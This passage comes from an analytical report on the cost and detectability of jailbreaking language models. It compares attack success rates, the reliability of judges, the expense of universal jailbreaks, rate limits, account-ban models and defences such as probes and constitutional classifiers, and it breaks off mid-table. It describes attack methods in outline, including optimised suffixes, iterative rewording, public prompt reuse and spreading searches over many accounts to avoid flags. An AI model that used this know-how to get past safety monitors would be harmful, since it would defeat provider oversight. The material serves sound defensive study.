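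The fixed personas are old prompts that circulated widely, and Luo and Han think developers have trained newer models against them. One of the personas still worked against Vicuna on all 100 goals.

The template with an optimised suffix has only one version, so its success rate with one request can be compared directly with its rate over the full budget of 15. On Claude Sonnet 4, a single request succeeded 12% of the time, and 15 requests achieved 44% of the goals. If the attempts had been independent, 15 requests would have achieved about 85% of them. The 44% figure is nearly four times the single-request rate, which is the one that matters for a single-query jailbreak.

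Luo and Han switched off reasoning in the target models to compare their basic safety behaviour under the same conditions. They also left out the strongest commercial models, partly because attacks on them almost never succeeded in trial runs. Their figures are useful for comparing attacks, but probably overstate the danger to a service that runs a current model with reasoning on.

### How much the replies help

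In Luo and Han's tests, repeatedly sending a fixed prompt worked better than an iterative attack, even though the iterative attack could use refusals to improve its prompts. TAP, which tries many rewordings and develops the promising ones, had 80 requests per goal and achieved far fewer goals than SequentialBreak, the fixed prompt, did with 36.

The comparison is a little unfair to TAP because TAP depends on a helper language model to write its rewordings, and Luo and Han used Vicuna 13B, a weak model by current standards. Tan and colleagues used the somewhat stronger Mixtral 8x7B and allowed only ten requests per goal. TAP succeeded on 67% of goals against GPT-4.1 mini and 62% against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only 15% against the newer Claude Haiku 5.5. Against the same three models, Tan and colleagues' own attack succeeded on 78%, 66% and 19% of goals, and PAIR, an older iterative attack,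 on 39%, 22% and 2%. The targets and goals differ from Luo and Han's, but the results suggest that a good helper model can matter more than being allowed many requests.

Some evidence also suggests that feedback adds little. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that several rounds of adaptation were no more successful than repeating the first round. If this holds more widely, much of the success that iterative attacks seem to gain from feedback comes from making more attempts.

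The number of answers each attack is allowed can determine which one appears stronger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compares an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. Against Vicuna, rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it was allowed up to 25 answers per goal and the story only one. When both were allowed at most five, rewriting trailed by 50 points. The figure of 25 also understates the traffic, because the rewriting attack used the target model to rewrite requests and check for refusals. A provider would presumably have logged those queries too.

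### One message or several

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 commercial models. Both work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in alarming results. They sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts, one try each. They also ran nearly 1,500 multi-turn conversations across all the models, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies.

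| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Conley and Chang conclude that a model's single-turn score does not predict how well it will resist a longer attack. For eight of the 15 models, the single-turn and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Grok was tested twice, with only the reasoning setting changed. Turning reasoning on halved the multi-turn rate and lowered the single-turn rate by about 10 points.

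The Amazon results are a reason for caution. On all three Amazon models, the multi-turn success rate was at least 26 points lower than the single-turn rate. An attacker with several messages can do everything that an attacker with one message can, so in a fair comparison the extra messages should not make an attack much weaker. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different material. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice had the highest success rates in the single-turn test, while the multi-turn test included murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract hidden instructions. Conley and Chang had also chosen the prompts partly for their high success rates.

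The two percentages may count different things. The multi-turn rate is a share of 6,986 "attacks", and the average conversation contained almost five. If an attack means one of the attacker's messages, the share of conversations that eventually produced a harmful answer could be much higher than the rate in the table. Chouldechova and colleagues call such comparisons apples-to-oranges. The ranking of models within each column is more reliable than the difference between the columns.

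In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang argues that single-turn scores describe "scenarios that attackers don't use", because real attackers continue after a refusal. That is surely true of many attackers, including the library's first reader, but not of someone who arrives with a prompt that already works. For a provider worried about such people, single-turn scores are more useful than multi-turn ones, because they give the share of prepared prompts that succeeded on the first and only request. That share was about 1 in 46 on Claude Opus 4.5 and nearly 2 in 3 on Nova Micro.

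Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters that finished products usually add. A provider with a good guard model should see lower figures in both columns.

### Successes that are not worth having

All these rates depend on a judge, and judges make mistakes. Luo and Han compared four judges' labels with human labels. On answers from undefended models, the best judge matched the human labels 82% of the time and the worst 69%. Luo and Han deliberately included disputed cases, so the error rate on ordinary answers is probably lower.

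The more requests an attack makes per goal, the more a judge's errors can inflate its measured success rate. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless answers as successful jailbreaks, and the errors are independent. If an attack draws 36 harmless answers for one goal, the chance that the judge counts at least one as a success is 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52%. A useless attack could then appear to succeed on about half its goals, compared with 2% if it made one request per goal.

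Some judges try to measure whether an answer would be useful, instead of only whether the model refused. StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring method, asks whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is specificity and c is how convincing the answer is. A refusal always scores 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for being convincing scores 0.625, which passes the cutoff of 0.5 in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*.

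That paper shows how much the choice of judge can matter. One of its attacks translates requests into languages for which models have little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. This attack scored 96.0%, the highest of eight, when judged by a check for refusal phrases, but 2.7%, the lowest, when judged by a model following StrongREJECT's instructions. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers, and 31 merely translated the request back into English, apparently because the model treated the prompt as a translation task.

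However, a judging method that sounds stricter does not always give a lower success rate. A third judge, trained on human preferences between answers, gave the science-fiction attack a success rate of 0%, while the StrongREJECT instructions gave it 37%. The paper has no human labels for these answers, so it does not show which judge was wrong.

StrongREJECT gives higher scores to answers that are specific and convincing, but a convincing answer can still be false. The library's assistant might confidently name the wrong murderer. The "jailbreak tax" is the loss of ability that a jailbreak causes in the target model. If a model normally answers a share A of test questions correctly, and A′ under the jailbreak, the relative loss is (A − A′)/A.

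The tax affects the number of requests an attack takes, because an attacker who gets a poor answer may have to ask again. Zhu and colleagues found that the loss was smaller in stronger models and depended on the type of task. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced performance by 22% on difficult science questions that require reasoning and by 12% on biology questions that mostly require recall. Longer jailbreak prompts tended to cause larger losses. Attacks that did not use ciphers reduced performance by only a few per cent on every model except the smallest.

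These figures are somewhat favourable to the attacker. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking the question and reported the best, but a person making one request would have to guess which to use. They also used multiple-choice questions, which are easier to get right than a long set of instructions. In a preliminary test on a longer, multi-step task, the average loss was 40%, even though the test used a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals.

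Still, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning did better on all five tests than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe. The advice seems right for short factual answers, where one good reply may be all the attacker needs. For long projects, the tax may still force an attacker to send more queries.

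### Preparation on other models

A prompt that works on the first request has usually cost somebody many earlier requests, perhaps to a different model or months before.

The clearest examples are transfer attacks with optimised suffixes. With the settings in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, making one suffix takes 250 rounds of up to 512 candidates each, or up to 128,000 in total. The finished suffix then counts as a single attempt.

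Suffixes of this kind no longer transfer well to better-defended models. Luo and Han took two from the public files of the paper that introduced the method and made three more on Vicuna and Llama 2. Within 15 requests per goal, these five suffixes succeeded on 99% of goals against GPT-3.5, 15% against GPT-4o and 2% against Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests did better on Claude, at 5%. But the template in the table above, which also included a ready-made suffix from a public repository, reached 44% on the same model. An attacker cannot tell in advance which prompts will transfer, so it is hard to avoid trying several on the target unless somebody else already has.

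Fluent wordings, such as Li and colleagues' strategies, may transfer between models better than strings of random characters because they do not depend on one model's quirks. The best recent evidence comes from a large test of prompts assembled from public techniques.

### The price of a reusable prompt

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, measured how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak for several leading models. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced tester had put together by hand.

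The harmful goals fell into five domains involving weapons and cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the goals in one domain. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight goals per domain, dropped it if it worked on fewer than half, and tested the rest in two larger rounds. The attack did not adapt to the model's replies, although some combinations included a scripted second message.

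| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The costs are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on a model by the number of jailbreaks found. The number of requests better measures what a provider could notice. The first round alone sent 40 requests for each random combination, so the search took at least 630 requests per jailbreak found on Grok 4.5 and at least 2,200 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A provider looking for such searches would have had plenty of evidence.

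Experience greatly reduced the amount of searching needed. Of the 500 combinations the expert chose, 77% were universal in at least one domain on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6% and 2% of the random ones. The expert had not tailored them to either model. Somebody with the same knowledge could therefore expect their first choice to work quite often on these two models, in which case there would be no search to detect.

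FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that a $58 attack drew out harmful information "across every domain we tested" on Grok 4.5. The technical report does not support this. It gives $58 as the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for biology on that model.

Timm and colleagues also calculated what an attacker would pay to find one jailbreak and confirm that it was reliable. They calculated that confirming a candidate takes 103 requests. Depending on the domain, the total cost was $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures exclude biology, where they found no universal jailbreak on either model. An attacker who wants only one answer can skip the confirmation.

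For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,200 in any domain, if one exists. The estimate assumes that the attacker searches the same collection of building blocks at random. An attacker who has a new idea or adapts to the models' replies might spend less. Penligent, a cybersecurity website, cites OpenAI's documentation in reporting that government testers found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some of them within hours. OpenAI says it fixed the specific attacks before release, which may partly explain why FAR.AI found none.

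The counts for the weaker models are probably too low. Timm and colleagues' automated judges agreed with human testers on 89% of 600 answers, but they missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and counted only 2.3% of the failures as jailbreaks. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct.

The same study indicates how many failures a provider could count automatically. Timm and colleagues sent the harmful goals to each model without any jailbreak and recorded how often the service blocked the request before the model wrote anything. Fable 5 blocked all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked nearly all the requests about biology, but neither it nor Grok 4.5 blocked any about cyberattacks. When requests weren't blocked, the models almost always refused them in ordinary text. If a provider counts only blocked requests, someone could fail repeatedly at getting help with cyberattacks from Gemini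 or Grok without adding to the count.

### Public prompts and expert hours

Public collections save an attacker much of the work, but prompts copied from them word for word soon stop working. Timm and colleagues adapted the techniques they found instead of copying the prompts, because they expected providers to have blocked the well-known versions. The old personas failed in Luo and Han's tests, which supports this expectation. A technique may still work after a provider has blocked one example of it.

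A prompt that is new to a provider can take very little effort to use. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Davies says his team needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model, because a public attack that the team already knew still worked. A second model, released six months later, took more than seven hours. UK AISI describes this as a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse.

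The institute has nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, though the time needed varies greatly. One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other kinds of harm, according to Davies. Among the newest models from different companies at the time, some took about half an hour and others about 5 hours. Davies credits the longer times to deliberate work by some companies, such as adding classifiers, and found that more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak. More recently, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

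Hours of expert work are a rough measure, as Davies admits, and they don't directly measure the number of requests. A tester might spend seven hours thinking and send 50 requests, or leave a program running and send thousands. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports an automated search that found universal jailbreaks after about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 800,000 against OpenAI's. The searches drew many flags, but the accounts were exempt from bans. They cost roughly $330 and $210, respectively. FAR.AI's random search jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro for a similar price with a tiny fraction of the requests, so a low price does not mean that a search sent few requests or drew few flags.

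### Developing a prompt and using it

Developing a prompt and using it are separate activities, and they leave very different records. Suppose it takes D requests to develop a prompt that works with probability p each time, and people then use it to get m answers. If failed attempts are simply repeated and the attempts are independent, the average number of requests per answer is

D/m + 1/p.

Suppose a prompt works 75% of the time and took 630 requests to find, which is about the minimum for Grok 4.5. If only its developer uses it, to get one answer, that answer takes about 631 requests. If 100 people use it to get one answer each, the average is below 8 requests per answer. As more people use the prompt, the average approaches 1/p, where p is the success rate, or about 1.3 requests.

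The average also doesn't show who sent each query. One reader might spend an evening sending the library's assistant 630 versions of a question, then post the successful one on a forum for fans of detective fiction. The provider would have a long and suspicious record for that reader's account, but only one or two requests from each forum member who used the posted version, and three quarters of them would get the ending on their first try. If the first reader had spread the search over 30 accounts, each would have sent 21 requests, well within the hourly limit of sixty.

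## What rate limits can and cannot stop

The library's limit of sixty questions an hour is strict by commercial standards. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a business that has bought $5 of credit can send 5,000 requests a minute to the company's Astra models.

### How providers count

Providers usually cap requests and tokens separately, and a customer who reaches either cap gets an error message until some of the allowance returns. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes an allowance that refills continuously instead of resetting every minute. If the maximum is B, the refill rate is r per second and a customer has b left, then after t seconds without requests the customer has

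min(B, b + rt).

A limit of 60 requests a minute can mean one request a second in practice, so a sudden burst may fail even if the total for the minute is low. Google resets its daily quotas at midnight Pacific time and limits how much some customers can spend in any ten-minute period.

| Entry-level paid tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | 4,000 | 500,000 in, 100,000 out | $500 a month |
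| OpenAI, Astra models | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | $500 a month |
| Google, Gemini models | varies by model | varies by model | $10 per ten minutes for some accounts |

Customers often reach the token limit before the request limit. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long, a Fable 5.2 customer can get 100 answers a minute, far fewer than the 4,000 requests allowed. Huang and colleagues' invented codes took up to 50,000 tokens per prompt, and this customer could still send ten prompts of that length a minute.

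Anthropic may start new customers with lower limits, which it describes as part of its protection against fraud and abuse. It also limits how fast usage can grow, so a customer cannot jump from a few requests a minute to the maximum.

OpenAI sets these limits for organisations and projects, not for individual users, so all the library's readers share one allowance. One reader's 500 questions might not bring the library near its limit. OpenAI therefore advises developers to cap each user's requests themselves, and to block or review anyone who exceeds the cap. The library's limit of sixty questions an hour would be such a cap.

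### What the limits are for

The three companies give similar reasons for their limits: sharing capacity fairly, keeping the service stable, avoiding unexpected bills and preventing abuse. OpenAI's example of abuse is someone trying to overload the service with requests. A jailbreak doesn't strain the servers this way, since a harmful answer takes about as much computing as a harmless one of the same length.

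Rate limits are better suited to extraction, or distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk to train another model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* reports that another company, StepFun, spread its requests over pools of accounts, which helped it avoid rate limits.

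A single answer is almost useless to a company trying to distill a model, so any limit on volume reduces the harm. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data harvested by about 90 to 99%. A cut that large would seriously set back someone who needs millions of answers, but it might make no difference to someone who needs only one.

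### A simple model of flags and bans

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are not measured. Suppose each request has a chance p of getting a harmful answer and a chance d of being flagged, and the provider bans the account at the k-th flag. Flags are recorded but do not block answers. Assume that success and flagging are independent of each other and of what happened to earlier requests.

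The chance that the first success comes on request n is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹p, because the first n − 1 requests must fail. The average number of requests to the first success is therefore

Σ n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹p = 1/p.

By the same reasoning, a flag arrives every 1/d requests on average, and the k-th flag after k/d requests. A share p of those requests succeed, so the average number of harmful answers by the time of the ban is

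kp/d.

To find the chance S of getting an answer before any flag, consider a single request. It succeeds without a flag with probability p(1 − d), and the attacker has what they wanted. It draws a flag with probability d, and the chance of a clean record is gone. Otherwise nothing has changed and the attacker tries again. So

S = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − d)S,

which gives

S = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + d).

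Two attackers might face the same rule, which closes an account at its third flag. One uses an iterative attack whose requests rarely work and often look suspicious, while the other has a single-query jailbreak that usually works and is rarely flagged.

| | Iterative attack | Single-query attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per request, p | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Chance of a flag per request, d | 0.5 | 0.02 |
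| Average requests to the first success | 100 | 1.25 |
| Average requests to the third flag | 6 | 150 |
| Average successes by the third flag | 0.06 | 120 |
| Chance of a success before any flag | 1% | 97.5% |

The iterative attacker needs about 100 requests for each answer but can send only about six before the ban, so each answer would use up roughly 17 accounts. The single-query attacker gets 120 answers from one account.

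The provider could ban accounts at the first flag instead of the third. That would reduce the single-query attacker's total from 120 answers to 40, but it would also ban more innocent users. The chance of getting the first answer without a flag (S) would still be 97.5%, because the number of flags that triggers a ban (k) affects only what happens after the first flag.

Better detection would help more. If the monitor flagged half of the single-query attacker's exchanges, the average number of answers by the third flag would fall to 4.8, and the chance of getting one before the first flag to 44%.

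Real attacks don't fit these assumptions exactly. In an iterative attack, the attacker learns from refusals, so p should rise over time. Successful requests are probably less likely to be flagged than failed ones, since a wording that gets past the target model may also get past the monitor. In the iterative case, this could raise the chance of an unflagged success from 1% to at most 2%. The assumption that flags are independent matters more for the single-query attack, because a monitor that misses a wording once will probably miss it again. Some wordings could then produce far more than 120 answers, while others would quickly lead to a ban.

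### The first answer and the fortieth

Suppose the library limits each reader to 50 questions a day and never bans anyone. The iterative attacker would need two days on average to send 100 requests and get one answer. The single-query attacker would usually have an answer within minutes, since the chance that five requests in a row fail is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. To delay that first answer noticeably, the library would have to limit readers to about one question a day.

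The limit has a much larger effect on volume. With 50 requests a day and an 80% success rate, the attacker can get about 40 harmful answers a day.

A low rate limit also gives the provider time to respond. At the library's limit of 50 requests a day, the third flag arrives after three days on average. At 100 requests a minute, which the Fable 5.2 limits would allow with 1,000-token answers, it would arrive after a minute and a half. If a reviewer then took a day to act, the attacker could get another 40 answers under the library's limit. Under the Fable 5.2 limits, the attacker could in theory get up to 115,000, although the monthly spending cap would probably stop them sooner.

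### Projects that need many answers

Defenders of rate limits can reply that a single answer rarely does much damage. Someone trying to build a weapon or break into a company has to solve many problems in turn, and each solution raises new questions. If serious misuse requires many answers, slowing an attacker after the first one is still useful.

In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, a novice works on such a project for at least two weeks. In their example, experts judge that the novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day, because other work takes up most of the project's time.

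That judgement is a problem for rate limits. Three answers a day for two weeks is 42 answers, and the single-query attacker would need about 53 requests to get them, or fewer than four a day. A limit of 50 requests a day would never affect this person, and a limit low enough to do so would make the assistant useless to almost everyone else.

Bans do not reliably stop the project either. With d = 0.02, those 53 requests would draw about one flag on average, and the chance of reaching three is about 9%. A project that needs r answers draws rd/p flags on average, so one that needed 500 would draw 12 or 13, and a ban would be almost certain. If serious misuse needs many answers, that is therefore a stronger reason to monitor an account over weeks than to limit its requests per minute or per day.

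Cyberattacks can need far more requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations from December 2025 to August 2026 in which AI agents searched for targets, broke into systems and copied data, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. In one case, attackers copied login tokens for more than 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. An operation run this way must send many requests, but Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, so they are not typical of misuse.

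A cap of 50 requests a day would cripple such an operation, but it would also cripple the agents that honest programmers use, which is why commercial limits run to thousands of requests a minute. Limits for new customers do not always help, because an attacker may use an established account. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a key to an AI service from one of their victims and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would have appeared to come from an established customer, so that customer's limits would have applied.

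Providers can also look more closely at users who send many requests. OpenAI says a high volume of recent requests about cybersecurity or biology can trigger an additional safety check. It also temporarily revokes access to some of its models when suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a set threshold. If a business customer identifies its individual users, OpenAI may cut off only the user responsible, after a human review and warnings. In the model's terms, these measures raise d as an attacker makes more requests, so they do little to stop someone who asks only once.

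### Slowing the search for a new prompt

Rate limits can still make it harder to find a working prompt if the attacker has to search on the protected model. FAR.AI's random search needed at least 630 requests for each universal jailbreak it found on Grok 4.5, and one of UK AISI's automated searches took about 660,000.

| Size of search | At 50 requests a day | At 4,000 requests a minute |
|---|---|---|
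| 630 requests | 13 days | under 10 seconds |
| 660,000 requests | 36 years | under 3 hours |

Token limits would lengthen the times in the last column, but the difference would still be very large. A strict limit on each user would make the larger search impractical from one account, while the limits providers give businesses would hardly slow it. A monthly cap of $500 would not have prevented UK AISI's search, which cost about $330.

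Flags would be a greater obstacle than the limit on requests. UK AISI's accounts were exempt from bans. If half of the requests in such a search were flagged and accounts were banned at their third flag, each account would last six requests on average, and the search would use up about 110,000 accounts.

### More than one account

An attacker with several accounts can multiply every limit that applies per account. Under the library's limit, the single-query attacker could get about 40 harmful answers a day from each account. Anthropic found that one network selling access to distillers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and such networks replaced accounts as the company banned them. At 50 requests a day each, 20,000 accounts could send a million requests a day. At that rate, the 24,000 accounts in the distillation campaigns could have collected all 16 million exchanges in about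 two weeks.

The cost of an account therefore matters as much as the limit on it. An attacker uses up an average of d/(kp) accounts per harmful answer, which is about 17 for the iterative attacker and less than a hundredth of one for the single-query attacker.

A fake verification for a social media account can cost as little as 8 cents (Min, 2025, *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*). At that price, verifying 17 accounts would cost less than $1.50, though AI companies may be harder to fool than social networks.

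Identity checks can greatly slow an attacker who needs many accounts. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*, describes a plan to require a government-issued ID from organisations that want to use certain advanced models. Each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. An iterative attacker with one genuine ID would need about four years to open 17 accounts. The single-query attacker needs only one account, so the rule would hardly delay them, although it would give the provider a name to investigate afterwards.

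The business that runs an application has to control its own users' accounts too. OpenAI can block an individual user, but warns developers that this works only if they stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The library could require a library card number, which most readers would find harder to replace than an email address.

Providers can also look for signs that many accounts belong to one operation. A joint advisory from the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026), recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. An account that sends one prepared question would not show this sign.

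### Practice on open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, so an attacker can test thousands of wordings on it without hitting a rate limit or being flagged. Clymer and colleagues account for this by letting their hired testers use other AI models, search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets, as a real attacker could.

Practice helps only if the wording also works on the target model. Suppose one in ten practised wordings does, and half of the requests still draw flags, so that p = 0.1 and d = 0.5. The first success then takes 10 requests on average instead of 100. The attacker gets an average of 0.6 answers per account by the third flag, and so uses fewer than two accounts per answer instead of 17. Even a modest rate of transfer would remove much of the protection that bans give against an iterative attack.

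How often a jailbreak prompt transfers depends heavily on the target model. FAR.AI's collection of public techniques produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so an attacker who wants one for a model like these may have to search on the model itself, where every failed attempt counts against the rate limit and may trigger a flag. Rate limits are therefore most useful on models that already resist prompts found elsewhere. On a weaker model, the attacker can do most of the searching elsewhere and then need only a request or two on the target.

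## Judging a single exchange

To stop the first harmful answer from a prompt that already works, a provider has to judge that exchange alone. The provider can check the request when it arrives, the target model's internal activity as it runs, the answer as the model writes it, or the request and answer together.

### Reading the request

An input classifier can stop a jailbreak before the model writes anything. It works best when the text shows the purpose of the request, so it would probably catch a library reader who poses as the novelist's sister and asks for the murderer's name. Requests it can't decode are harder to catch, and guard models missed nearly all of FlipAttack's reversed prompts. The request for a contrasting review is also hard to catch, because the classifier has to work out what the answer would contain.

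Some input-side defences look for unusual text, or alter the prompt in the hope of breaking the attack, without trying to understand the request. *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit from August 2026, tested five such defences on single messages, along with a monitor for longer conversations. It used six open models and 100 jailbreak prompts, most of them from public sources. On average, the prompts succeeded 13.3% of the time without any defence and between 10.7% and 16.0% of the time with one.

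These defences were designed mainly to stop optimised suffixes. SmoothLLM's random changes break a fragile suffix, but a role-play story keeps its meaning despite a few typos. Erase-and-Check deletes text from the end of the prompt and runs a filter on what remains, which exposes a harmful request with a suffix attached. In a fluent jailbreak, the harmful meaning runs through the whole text, and the success rate was 13.2% however much the defence deleted. The perplexity filter flagged nothing in 3,000 checks.

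The perplexity filter flagged nothing, yet the success rate on the model Phi-4 was 24% without it and 11% with it. That difference must have come from something else, such as random variation between runs. It casts doubt on the audit's finding that some defences make models less safe, since the largest such effect, SmoothLLM raising Phi-4's rate from 24% to 38%, is about the same size. SmoothLLM also did well against the inverted questions of Sachdeva and colleagues, so it can help against some fluent attacks. The choice of model mattered more than any of the defences, as four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any added defence, while Granite 4.1 answered 56.

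### Reading the model's internal activity

The target model has to recover at least part of a disguised request's meaning to answer it. A probe, the simple kind of classifier that Zhang and colleagues used on guard models, can check the target model's internal activity for that meaning without having to decode the request.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4. At each token t, it takes the numbers that represent the token in every layer of the model, ψₜ, and combines them into a score:

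zₜ = w · ψₜ + b.

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The function 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the score z into a probability of harm. During training, the probe averages its scores over 16 tokens so that one alarming word does not make it classify a harmless answer as harmful.

The probe has to score an answer before it is complete, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. An honest review and a spoiler might open with the same paragraph. If that paragraph were labeled harmless in one case and harmful in the other, the probe would learn to give it an intermediate score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each token's error in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ/τ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Tokens that the probe already scores as harmless then add little to the training loss, while a confident false alarm adds a lot.

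A probe adds almost no computation because it reads internal values that the model has to calculate anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack exercises, and the attack success rate was about 1.4%, nearly as low as with a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so nobody could adapt them to the probe.

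A probe can fail if the model does not internally represent a request as harmful. Chua and colleagues found that requests hidden in program code produced internal activity in Llama 3.1 8B much like that of harmless requests, at least until the answer began. Only someone who runs the model can read its internal activity, so the library, which rents its model, would depend on the provider to install a probe.

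### Reading the answer as it is written

A plain-language answer reveals the purpose of a disguised request. However the library reader words the question, a useful reply has to identify the murderer, and an output classifier can look for the name.

To avoid this check, an attacker has to disguise the answer as well, which makes the model's task harder. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks that disguise both sides of the exchange. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of a set of difficult science questions right, but it got 49% under one jailbreak and 32% under the other.

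*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system that combines input and output checks. The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow or block. The library's version might allow discussion of themes and style but forbid naming the culprit. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each category. Other steps translate, paraphrase and disguise the examples, and the classifiers learn from the results. If a new danger appears, the developers can change the list and generate new examples.

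After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can read the answer as it is generated, but the classifier can't take back what they have already seen. During testing, a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and as a result one tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. The murderer's name takes only a few tokens, so the library's classifier would have to stop the answer before the name appeared.

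Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and none contained more than five in full detail. Many of the best reports scored well by exploiting the grading method instead of getting past the classifiers.

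The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too strict to sell. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which covered chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model's safety training alone. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, not on this version with the low refusal rate.

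Sharma and colleagues also measured what each part of the prototype contributed, using a sample of the testers' prompts. With safety training alone, 14% of these prompts succeeded. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

### Reading request and answer together

Some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question. If a user asks a harmful yes-or-no question and the assistant replies "Yes", an output classifier that sees only the reply cannot detect the harm. Anthropic's testing found that attackers could exploit this kind of gap in the 2025 design.

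Cunningham and colleagues closed the gap with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then checks each new piece of the answer alongside it. This was expensive, so they also tried cheaper arrangements in which a light check reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. In the final version, the light check is a probe. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate exchange classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

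z(final) = 0.55 z(probe) + 0.45 z(classifier).

In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Test requests | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
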